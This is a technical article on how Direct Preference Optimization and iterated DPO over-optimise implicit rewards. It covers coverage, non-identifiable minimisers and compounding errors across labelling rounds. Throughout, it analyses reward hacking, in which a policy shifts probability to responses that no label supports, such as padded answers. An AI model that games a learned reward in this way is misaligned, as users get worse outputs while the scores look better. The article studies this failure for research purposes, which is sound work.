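# Over-optimisation of implicit rewards in Direct Preference Optimization, and how repeated labelling responds

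## How DPO turns a probability ratio into a reward

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. It also gives a score, or reward, to every response the model could write, most of which nobody has compared with anything. The comparisons do not determine the rewards of these responses, so one of them can end up with the highest reward of all. In DPO a response has a high reward exactly when training has raised its probability, so the model will also write that response more often, whether or not it is good.

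### From comparisons to a reward

Seen as a *policy*, a language model is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Preference data consist of triples: a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Getting from such triples to a reward takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden true reward $r^*$ and that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

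$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the one with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Because these probabilities depend only on the gap, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged. A reward's absolute level therefore cannot be determined from comparisons.

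Before DPO, the standard way to use such data was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. The developer first trains an explicit reward model, a separate network that outputs one number per response, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. Reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO, then adjusts the policy to maximise

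$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model before preference training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. The penalty is meant to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is still accurate.

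This objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. At $\beta = 0.1$, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

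The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got round it by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

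Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains involves only probabilities that the two models can compute. With $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training, the *implicit reward* of a response is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

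The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices under Bradley-Terry, with this implicit reward in place of the hidden true one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

DPO trains no second network and uses no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables loses no generality: if the reference model gives every response some probability, then for any reward function there is exactly one reward of this form that differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

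### What the loss leaves open

The proof establishes what the implicit reward *can* represent, but not which reward a finite set of comparisons selects. To see the difference, suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, and $\beta = 1$. A labeller has compared A with B many times, preferring A two times in three, and has never seen C.

| Response | Reference probability | Policy 1 | Implicit reward | Policy 2 | Implicit reward |
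|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.2 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.29 | 0.1 | −1.39 |
| C (never compared) | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 | 0.7 | 1.25 |

Under both policies, A's reward exceeds B's by 0.69, which predicts the observed two-in-three preference exactly, so the DPO loss is the same for both. But C has the lowest reward under the first policy and by far the highest under the second, which generates C 70% of the time. The labels don't distinguish between the two policies, so which one training produces depends on the network, its starting point and the details of optimisation.

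The gradient also has no term for C. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently puts in the wrong order. C's probability changes only because all responses share the network's weights and because probabilities must sum to one. The sum constraint means that the average of $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ under the reference policy always equals 1, so if training lowers the implicit reward of both responses in a pair, some other response's reward must rise.

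The implicit reward, averaged over the policy's own samples, equals $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference. So a DPO policy always scores at least as well as its reference on its own implicit reward, and its average score rises as the divergence grows, whether or not its outputs improve.

### Coverage

How much room the labels leave depends on *coverage*, which is how well the preference data represents the responses a policy may produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) says that a data source $\mu$ covers a policy $\pi$ if $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ stays below some constant for every prompt and response. If a response has a probability of one in a million under the source and one half under the policy, that constant must be at least 500,000. *Global* coverage requires a single constant that works for all policies. *Local* coverage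 is a much weaker condition because the constant only has to work for policies within a set KL divergence of the reference.

Either version is hard to satisfy in real training. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite a 2022 Anthropic training run in which the ratio between the trained and the initial policy averaged more than $e^{25}$, roughly 70 billion. They conclude that a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to be enough to learn the best policy.

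Measuring coverage by a ratio for each individual response is strict, though, because networks generalise. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) instead define coverage over features. They represent each response as a vector and require the data to vary in the directions in which the target policy's responses vary. The data can then cover a response they do not contain. How often a large network's internal features justify relying on this definition is an empirical question.

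### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* occurs when further training raises the learned reward while true quality stalls or falls. The classic measurement, which predates DPO, is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking true quality through many training runs would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so Gao et al. simulated them with a 6-billion-parameter *gold reward model*, whose scores they defined as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao et al. trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

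Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed $d(a - b\,d)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d(a - b \log d)$ for PPO, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. They chose the best-of-$n$ form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they checked it at $n = 60{,}000$.

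Proxies trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less decline, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The experimenters thought this result might depend on their training settings.

These were GPT-3 models, and the numbers belong to that period. The gold model was also a GPT-3 network, like the proxies, and people probably differ from a small reward model in more ways than a larger one of the same family does. The design has lasted better than the models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, in order to settle how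 the attainable gain depends on the amount of data. They prove, in a simplified model, that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $s$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Whichever of $K$ and the logarithm is smaller sets the limit. When data are the bottleneck, squaring the number of comparisons lifts the ceiling by only about 40%.

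The logarithm comes from the strong assumption that rewards are independent, so labels give no information about responses outside the compared pairs, and the best guess for an uncovered response's reward is the average. Real reward models generalise, yet the predicted shape fitted the measured peaks closely, with $R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.99 for noiseless labels and around 0.95 for noisy ones. The theorem also assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, which matters more for what follows. Repeated labelling deliberately breaks this assumption, because a policy that has learned from earlier labels supplies the next pairs.

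In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open whether over-optimisation also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that it does. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats over-optimisation as common to RLHF, DPO and selection among samples after training.

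### What a new round of labelling can renew

*Iterative DPO* collects new preference data in rounds instead of using a single fixed dataset. In each round, the current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch, a labeller decides which is better, and the DPO loss trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The updated policy then writes the responses for the next round.

Kim and colleagues analyse the simplest version, with two responses per prompt and training on only the newest batch. Dong and colleagues describe a general scheme that adds each new batch to all the earlier data. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes a variant in which the policy generates several responses, a preference model selects the pair with the clearest winner, and each round typically uses its own share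 of the prompts.

Three things can change between rounds: the sampled responses, the reference policy and the labeller. Discussions of "iterating" often run them together.

New samples change which responses get labelled. If a response's reward has risen without justification, the policy now writes that response more often, so it is more likely to appear in the next batch and be compared with another. The comparison can correct the error only if the labeller judges the response properly.

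Changing the reference policy changes what the penalty measures. Kim and colleagues keep the original model as the reference throughout. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods that change it. TR-DPO blends the reference towards the current policy or periodically replaces it, while IRPO and SPIN compare each round's policy with the previous round's. Suppose the labeller's reward $r$ stays the same and every round reaches its exact optimum. The solution formula then gives the same policy in every round if the reference is fixed. If each round instead uses the previous round's policy as its reference, each round multiplies in another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$. After $T$ rounds, the policy is the one that a single round would reach with $\beta$ divided by $T$, so ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are equivalent to one round at 0.01,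 and any error in $r$ is amplified too.

The labeller may be a person, a stronger language model, an explicit reward model or the policy itself. Open-source projects mostly cannot afford human labellers, so Dong and colleagues train a preference model once and use it to label the pairs in every round. "Refreshing the reward model" means replacing that frozen model, which changes only the labeller. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies such a loop, with PPO as the training step. Each round, the latest policy writes new pairs, a gold reward model labels them, and a new proxy reward model learns from the labels. The gold model's labels bring in outside information, whereas retraining a reward model on its own labels would bring in none. Zhang and colleagues use the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to argue more generally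 that passing data through a learned model cannot increase the information the data contain. Relabelling may still help a policy use that information better.

DPO's implicit reward changes with every update to the policy, but those changes come only from labels the policy has already trained on, so they add no new information about preferences. If the policy labels its own samples with the probabilities its implicit reward predicts, and the reference stays fixed, the expected gradient of the DPO loss is zero. If it instead labels the higher-scoring response as the winner, training widens the existing gap in reward between the two responses, even where no outside judgement supported that gap.

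## What the proofs say about responses missing from the data

When $\beta$ is small, a policy can come to produce mostly a response that was never compared with any other, even if the reward that the data doesn't support is modest. In an example with $\beta = 0.1$ and three possible responses to a prompt, the reference policy writes $y_1$ and $y_2$ 49.5% of the time each, and $y_3$ 1% of the time. Labellers have compared only $y_1$ with $y_2$, and $y_1$ wins about 55.5% of the time, which under Bradley-Terry means a reward gap of 0.22.

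Such a dataset can arise by chance. If every pair were sampled directly from this reference policy, a set of 100 pairs would have a 13% chance of containing no $y_3$.

Here are two policies that fit the labels equally well, named after the probability they give to $y_3$:

| Response | Reference probability | 1% policy | Implicit reward | 90% policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.495 | 0.891 | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.17 |
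| $y_2$ | 0.495 | 0.099 | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.39 |
| $y_3$ (never compared) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Both policies generate $y_1$ nine times as often as $y_2$, so both have a margin of 0.22 between the compared responses and minimise the DPO loss. The 90% policy implies that people would prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$ about 65% of the time. That preference rate is moderate, but no label supports it, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it corresponds to a ninetyfold increase in the probability of $y_3$.

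Suppose the rewards of the 1% policy are the true ones. The untrained reference then scores 0.05 below the optimum on the KL-penalised objective that DPO is meant to optimise, and the 90% policy scores 0.38 below it, so training has made the policy worse. Yet the 90% policy's rewards would look accurate in a test on responses sampled from the reference. Up to a constant shift, which does not affect comparisons, their mean squared error is below 0.005, because the only large error is on a response that makes up 1% of the sample.

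### How much freedom the labels leave

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Any policy that minimises the DPO loss still minimises it after you multiply its probabilities for all the compared responses to a prompt by a common factor and spread the remaining probability over the other responses in any way. The 90% policy comes from the 1% policy in this way, with a factor of about 0.1.

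In their 2024 paper on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through linear algebra. They put the log-ratios $\log \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of all possible prompts and responses into one vector. Each comparison becomes a row with $+1$ in the winner's position, $-1$ in the loser's and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying the row by the vector gives the margin between the two responses, divided by $\beta$. These rows form a matrix $Q$, and the loss depends on the policy only through $Q$ times the vector. Any change to the vector that $Q$ maps to zero, meaning any change in the *null space* of $Q$, therefore leaves the loss the same. This null space is enormous because $Q$ has one row per comparison but one column for every possible response to every prompt.

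They prove that infinitely many policies minimise the loss while giving probability to responses outside the data, provided two conditions hold. The null space must contain a non-zero vector that changes only compared responses, and every prompt must have at least one response outside the data. One can construct such a policy by lowering the log-probabilities of compared responses along the null-space vector, then raising the probability of a response outside the data until the probabilities sum to one.

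The null-space condition seems easier to meet than Rafailov and colleagues suggest. They describe it as the harder condition and use conflicting labels to meet it, but it holds for any preference dataset, because subtracting the same constant from the log-ratio of every compared response changes no margin. In a case with a single pair, conflicting labels instead ensure that the loss has a minimum. If $y_1$ won every time, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, without ever reaching a minimum.

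The paper's example has one vote for $y_1$ over $y_2$ and one vote the other way, and $y_3$ doesn't appear in the data. The paper lists $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ as minimisers. The margin between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is undefined at $(0, 0, 1)$, because both log-ratios are minus infinity. That policy still makes sense as a limit, because $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon, 1 - 2\varepsilon)$ minimises the loss for every positive $\varepsilon$, however small.

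The same reasoning applies to some responses that are in the data. If labellers have compared $y_1$ with $y_2$ and $y_4$ with $y_5$, but neither of the first pair with either of the second, the labels determine the reward gap within each pair but not how the rewards of one pair compare with those of the other. The labels can determine that only if a chain of comparisons links the two pairs.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss has exactly one minimiser if the sampling distribution and the reference policy both give every response a positive probability. The theorem concerns the loss averaged over unlimited samples, where every pair eventually appears, so no response is missing from the data.

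Real preference datasets are near the opposite extreme, with one label per pair and few repeated responses. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse the case in which no response occurs in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. A policy then approaches the minimum of the loss exactly when the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero while every preferred response keeps some probability. With 1,000 pairs, a policy could approach the minimum while giving each preferred response a probability of one in a million and putting the other 99.9% on text that appears nowhere in the data. Fisch and colleagues point out that raising $\beta$ can slow the optimiser's approach to such a solution but does not change which solutions are optimal.

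### Coverage bounds for DPO and for reinforcement learning

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy obtainable by fitting a reward model and then optimising it exactly also minimises the DPO loss, while DPO has additional minimisers. This seems to suggest that a separate reward model avoids the problem. Their proof that the additional minimisers exist uses a reference policy of $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and a single label for $y_1$ over $y_2$. DPO can end at $(0.1, 0, 0.9)$, but reinforcement learning cannot, because any positive probability on $y_3$ would make the KL penalty infinite.

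That argument requires the reference to give $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero, which a language model with an ordinary softmax output never gives to any token sequence. If the reference gives $y_3$ a tiny probability instead, the 2023 change of variables applies in full, and every policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the exact optimum for some reward function that fits the labels equally well. In the example with three responses, an explicit reward model could score $y_3$ 0.62 above $y_1$ and fit the labels just as well. Optimising exactly against that model would produce the 90% policy. Fitting a reward model to comparisons leaves the same rewards possible as DPO does, so any advantage it has over DPO must come from something else.

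Song and colleagues attribute the difference between DPO and reinforcement learning with an explicit reward to two things. Explicit rewards are bounded, and reinforcement learning measures the KL divergence on the policy's own samples. Their analysis assumes that the preference pairs come from the reference policy and that DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ against the true reward, averaged over the reference policy's responses. This is more accuracy than DPO could normally be expected to achieve. They prove that if global coverage fails, some policy that meets this accuracy condition still has an infinite KL divergence, and therefore an objective of minus infinity.

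In the construction, the reference covers $y_1$ and $y_2$ and gives $y_3$ zero probability. Lowering the optimal policy's implicit rewards for both covered responses by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ makes the mean squared error exactly $\varepsilon$. This multiplies each covered probability by $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, and the freed probability goes to $y_3$. Lowering each reward by 0.01 with $\beta = 0.1$ gives $y_3$ 9.5% of the policy's output. The KL divergence from the reference is infinite only because the reference gives $y_3$ zero probability, as it was for Xu and colleagues. A softmax model gives every response some probability, so the divergence is finite, but it can still be large. If the reference gives $y_3$ a probability of $e^{-100}$, which is not unusual for a specific paragraph of text, the 9.5% adds about 9 to the KL divergence.

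The upper bounds come from a common argument. The shortfall of a learned policy is at most the average error in its reward gaps, taken over pairs with one response from the optimal policy and one from the learned policy. The accuracy condition controls errors on the reference's responses only. Switching from one average to the other can inflate the error by as much as the coverage constant, which gives

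$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

$J$ is the KL-penalised objective under the true reward, and $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ are the global and local coverage constants. $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least one divided by the probability of the reference's rarest response. The KL divergence limit for $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is $2R'/\beta$, where $R'$ is the largest absolute score the explicit reward model can give.

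Song and colleagues concede that without the bound $R'$ their counterexample would also apply to reinforcement learning, since a reward model that gave $y_3$ an ever larger score would move all of the policy's probability onto $y_3$. They justify the bound by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores. DPO's implicit reward has no such bound, because it is the logarithm of a ratio whose denominator can be arbitrarily small.

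In reinforcement learning, the KL term applies to responses sampled from the policy, so it penalises a drift towards $y_3$ as soon as $y_3$ begins to appear. The DPO loss has no such penalty, and HyPO, a method from the same paper, adds it. DPO's guarantee also fails when the divergence is measured in the other direction, on the reference's samples. Song and colleagues take a response with reference probability $1/n^4$ and overstate its reward by $n$. The mean squared error is only $1/n^2$, but the divergence of the reference from the policy exceeds roughly $n/\beta - 4\log n$. At $n = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the error is 0.01 and the divergence is about 91.

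Bounded rewards guard against gibberish but do little about a bad response that the reference model already generates occasionally. If scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, exact optimisation can multiply a response's probability by at most about 22,000. Text that the reference model generates one time in a million can then reach about 2% of the output, and anything much rarer stays negligible. But the 90% policy requires only a 90-fold increase, which is well within the limit.

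The local constant can also be very large. Song and colleagues note that a policy within the permitted KL divergence can still have an exponentially large probability ratio for some response. Even using the factor of 22,000 directly, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 would require a root-mean-square reward error of around five in a million. The theorems give a finite guarantee for reinforcement learning and none for DPO, but they don't establish that reinforcement learning is safe with the reward models people train in practice.

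### When shared features carry the reward to unseen responses

These counterexamples treat each response as a separate object, whereas a neural network generalises from one response to another. The main dispute about how far the proofs apply is whether this generalisation helps or hurts.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO cannot promote good responses missing from the comparisons, however low the loss falls, because they receive no explicit gradient. Song and colleagues give an example in which DPO indirectly promotes such a response. Three responses are described by two features each, $y_1 = [1, 0]$, $y_2 = [\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$ and $y_3 = [0, 1]$. The log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a normalising constant. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and labellers compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$.

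The example as printed has true reward weights of $[10, 1]$, which makes $y_3$ the worst of the three responses and contradicts the stated conclusion. Swapping the weights to $[1, 10]$ fixes this and gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ true rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. The labels show that $y_2$ beats $y_1$ by 4.5. Moving from $y_1$ to $y_2$ shifts half a unit from one feature to the other, so the weights must differ by 9, which also puts $y_3$ 4.5 above $y_2$. At $\beta = 1$ the trained policy produces $y_3$ about 99% of the time. Both compared responses lose probability to $y_3$, which no labeller saw, and this is correct because $y_3$ has the highest true reward.

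The same group simulated 100 responses with 16 features each and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. The best response was not among those 50. Both DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward raised its probability, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data fell.

So a rising reward for an uncovered response isn't evidence of over-optimisation on its own. In the two-feature example, the labels do cover $y_3$ if coverage is defined over features, but the argument holds only if the true reward is also linear in those features. Suppose $y_2$ is somewhat longer than $y_1$, $y_3$ is much longer, and people like a little extra detail but hate padding. The labels and features could be the same as before, so DPO would produce the same policy, which would now write the padded answer 99% of the time.

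### When the policy cannot express the true reward

Shared features can also fail when every response appears in the data. The 2023 derivation assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution, but a network with finitely many parameters can represent only some, which restricts its implicit reward in the same way. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when the true reward lies outside the set the network can express, in which case statisticians call the model misspecified. With unlimited labels, DPO picks the expressible reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, measured by a sum of KL divergences over pairs, each weighted by how often that pair occurs in the data. The reward it picks therefore depends on the mix of pairs, even though every label comes from the same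 true reward.

The example has a best, a middle and a worst response, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the best response a weight of $e^{-\theta}$, the middle $e^{\theta}$ and the worst 1. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, which makes all three equally likely. Making the middle response more likely therefore always makes the best one less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, the labels correctly favour the middle one, and fitting them requires increasing $\theta$. DPO therefore ranks the middle response above the best. With only those comparisons and $\beta = 10$, the policy produces the middle response 37% of the time and the best 30%, and its average true reward drops from 1 to 0.97.

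Gopalan and colleagues use an approximation near the reference that requires a large $\beta$. In this example the margins are exactly proportional to $\theta$, so the reversal can occur at any $\beta$, but only if the dataset is lopsided. The slope of the loss at $\theta = 0$ shows that DPO moves $\theta$ the wrong way only if the number of middle-worst comparisons exceeds twice the number of best-middle comparisons plus 1.65 times the number of best-worst comparisons. With 100 of each of the other two kinds, that takes about 365 middle-worst comparisons. With equal numbers of all three, DPO would lower $\theta$, which is the right direction. Reinforcement learning on an accurate reward would lower $\theta$ whatever the counts.

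The uniform reference in this example satisfies global coverage with a constant of 3, and Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the optimal policy. Song and colleagues had proved that it is sufficient, but their theorem assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the data. No value of $\theta$ makes it accurate in this example, so the two results are compatible. Coverage keeps a small reward error from causing a large loss of quality, but it can't ensure that the error is small.

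Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the reward of each training response, with a penalty that keeps the offsets in directions that would not alter the reinforcement-learning solution. The offsets can then account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The base model answered 25% correctly, the DPO version 27% and the AuxDPO version 39%. The gain is large, but exam accuracy is only weak evidence about whether misplaced rewards caused DPO's lower score.

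Fresh samples don't necessarily make up for a limited policy either. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare DPO with reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. When the reward model can express the true reward but the policy model cannot express the optimal policy, reinforcement learning finds the best policy the model can express, but DPO may not. They construct a case in which online DPO, which draws its pairs from the current policy, ends at the same policy as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its loss close to the true objective.

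DPO has the advantage instead when the reward model is the weak component, because it can still recover the optimal policy while the two-stage method optimises a distorted reward. This case is realistic. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction following, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. If the policy and reward model have matching limitations, the two methods perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. With finite data, a separate reward model can also help when the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A suitable estimator for the explicit reward then has an error of order $k \log d / n$ after $n$ comparisons, whereas DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ in the task Shi and colleagues construct.

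*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO's derivation relies on a further, unstated assumption, that the optimal policy gives the preferred response in each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This assumption can fail. If the reference policy gives the preferred response 0.1% and the rejected one 50%, a reward gap of 0.22 at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by nine, and the optimal policy still generates the rejected response about 56 times as often. But the algebra of DPO does not seem to need the assumption, since it works with probabilities relative to the reference. The example is better read as a warning about the target, because a policy can have an accurate implicit reward and still generate the worse response more often than the better one.

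### Which solution training reaches

Proofs about minimisers show that a bad policy can minimise the DPO loss, but not how likely training is to reach one. Gopalan and colleagues note that it is unclear whether DPO could ever output the policy in the coverage counterexample. Answering that requires analysing the path training takes from the reference policy, where it normally starts.

Kim, Bai and colleagues prove that when responses are independent of each other, a gradient step leaves the probability of an uncovered response unchanged. This is nearly true for a softmax policy with one adjustable score, or logit, per response. The logit of $y_3$ stays fixed, but its probability changes slightly because the normalising sum changes. In the opening example, DPO raises the logit of $y_1$ and lowers that of $y_2$ by equal amounts until their odds are nine to one, which gives probabilities of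 about $(0.895, 0.099, 0.006)$. The loss permits the 90% policy, but training from the reference moves slightly away from it.

An uncovered response can gain probability if the reference strongly favours the rejected response. With reference probabilities of $(0.1, 0.89, 0.01)$, the same labels raise $y_3$ from 1% to 1.6%. But when each response has its own logit, DPO multiplies the probability of every uncovered response to a prompt by the same factor, so it cannot single out one of them for a large reward.

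One simulation by Song and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this. They set up 500 unrelated responses, collected comparisons for half of them, and found that DPO raised the average probability of the other half. That can't happen with a separate logit for each response, a uniform starting policy and plain gradient steps. Under those conditions, the changes to the compared logits add up to zero, so they can only increase the normalising sum and lower the total probability of the uncompared responses. The rise must therefore depend on some other detail, such as the parametrisation or the optimiser.

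In a real language model, all responses depend on the same weights, so training on a label for one response changes the probabilities of others by different amounts. Kim, Bai and colleagues took a single gradient step on one preference pair and found almost no change in unrelated responses but a noticeable rise in one similar in meaning to the preferred response. When they trained on many pairs at once, these side effects combined, and many of the *preferred* responses lost probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives an expression for how training on one pair changes the log-probability of a response outside that pair. Part of the change is the same for all outside responses. The rest depends on how the model's token predictions along that response relate to those along the trained pair. An outside response generally becomes more likely if it shares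 an opening with the preferred response, and less likely if it shares one with the rejected response.

So the same mechanism can lead DPO to promote either good or bad unseen responses. Xu and colleagues observed DPO promoting a bad response in a small network with eight prompts and eight responses, trained on a limited set of pairs. DPO raised the probability of one incorrect unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. Their learned reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO, with its KL penalty, kept those responses' probabilities low.

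Fisch and colleagues go furthest towards proving that training itself reaches a degenerate policy. They study a bag-of-words model, which chooses each word independently and ignores order. Suppose the preferred response is "the cat sat down" and the rejected one is "the cat sat still". The words they share cancel, so each gradient step raises the weight of "down" and lowers that of "still". As "down" becomes more likely in every position, the other three words become less likely, and the preferred sentence eventually loses nearly all its probability to "down down down down". The effect is worst when the two responses are nearly identical, because the few words that differ receive the whole update. The proof doesn't apply to a transformer, which conditions each word on the ones before it and could learn to write "down" only after "the cat sat".

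## What the proofs say about repeated rounds of labelling

One round of DPO can leave a response with a reward that no label supports. A second round may shrink, preserve or multiply that reward, depending on who labels the new pairs and which model serves as the reference. The algebra is simplest when every round reaches the exact minimum of its loss, but real training stops well short of that, so the results are a better guide to whether the reward grows or shrinks than to how much it changes.

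### The same labeller every round

If the labeller's reward $r$ never changes and each round takes the last policy as its reference, then, as noted earlier, each round contributes another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$. After $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{T\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

If the labeller overrates a response by $e$ in every round and the reference is updated between rounds, the response's odds against a correctly scored one are too high by a factor of $\exp(Te/\beta)$ after $T$ rounds. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $e = 0.2$, that factor is 7.4 after one round and about 403 after three. With a fixed reference, it stays at 7.4.

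True differences in reward also compound, and they determine which errors matter in the end. If a response is truly 0.1 worse than the best one, an error of 0.2 in its favour puts it 0.1 ahead, and its odds against the best response grow 2.7-fold each round, or 22,000-fold over ten rounds. If it is truly 0.3 worse, the same error still leaves it 0.1 behind, and its odds shrink 2.7-fold each round. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that exact updates of this kind converge to the base policy restricted to the responses with the highest reward. When the reward comes from a labeller, these are the responses the labeller rates highest, even if they are not truly the best.

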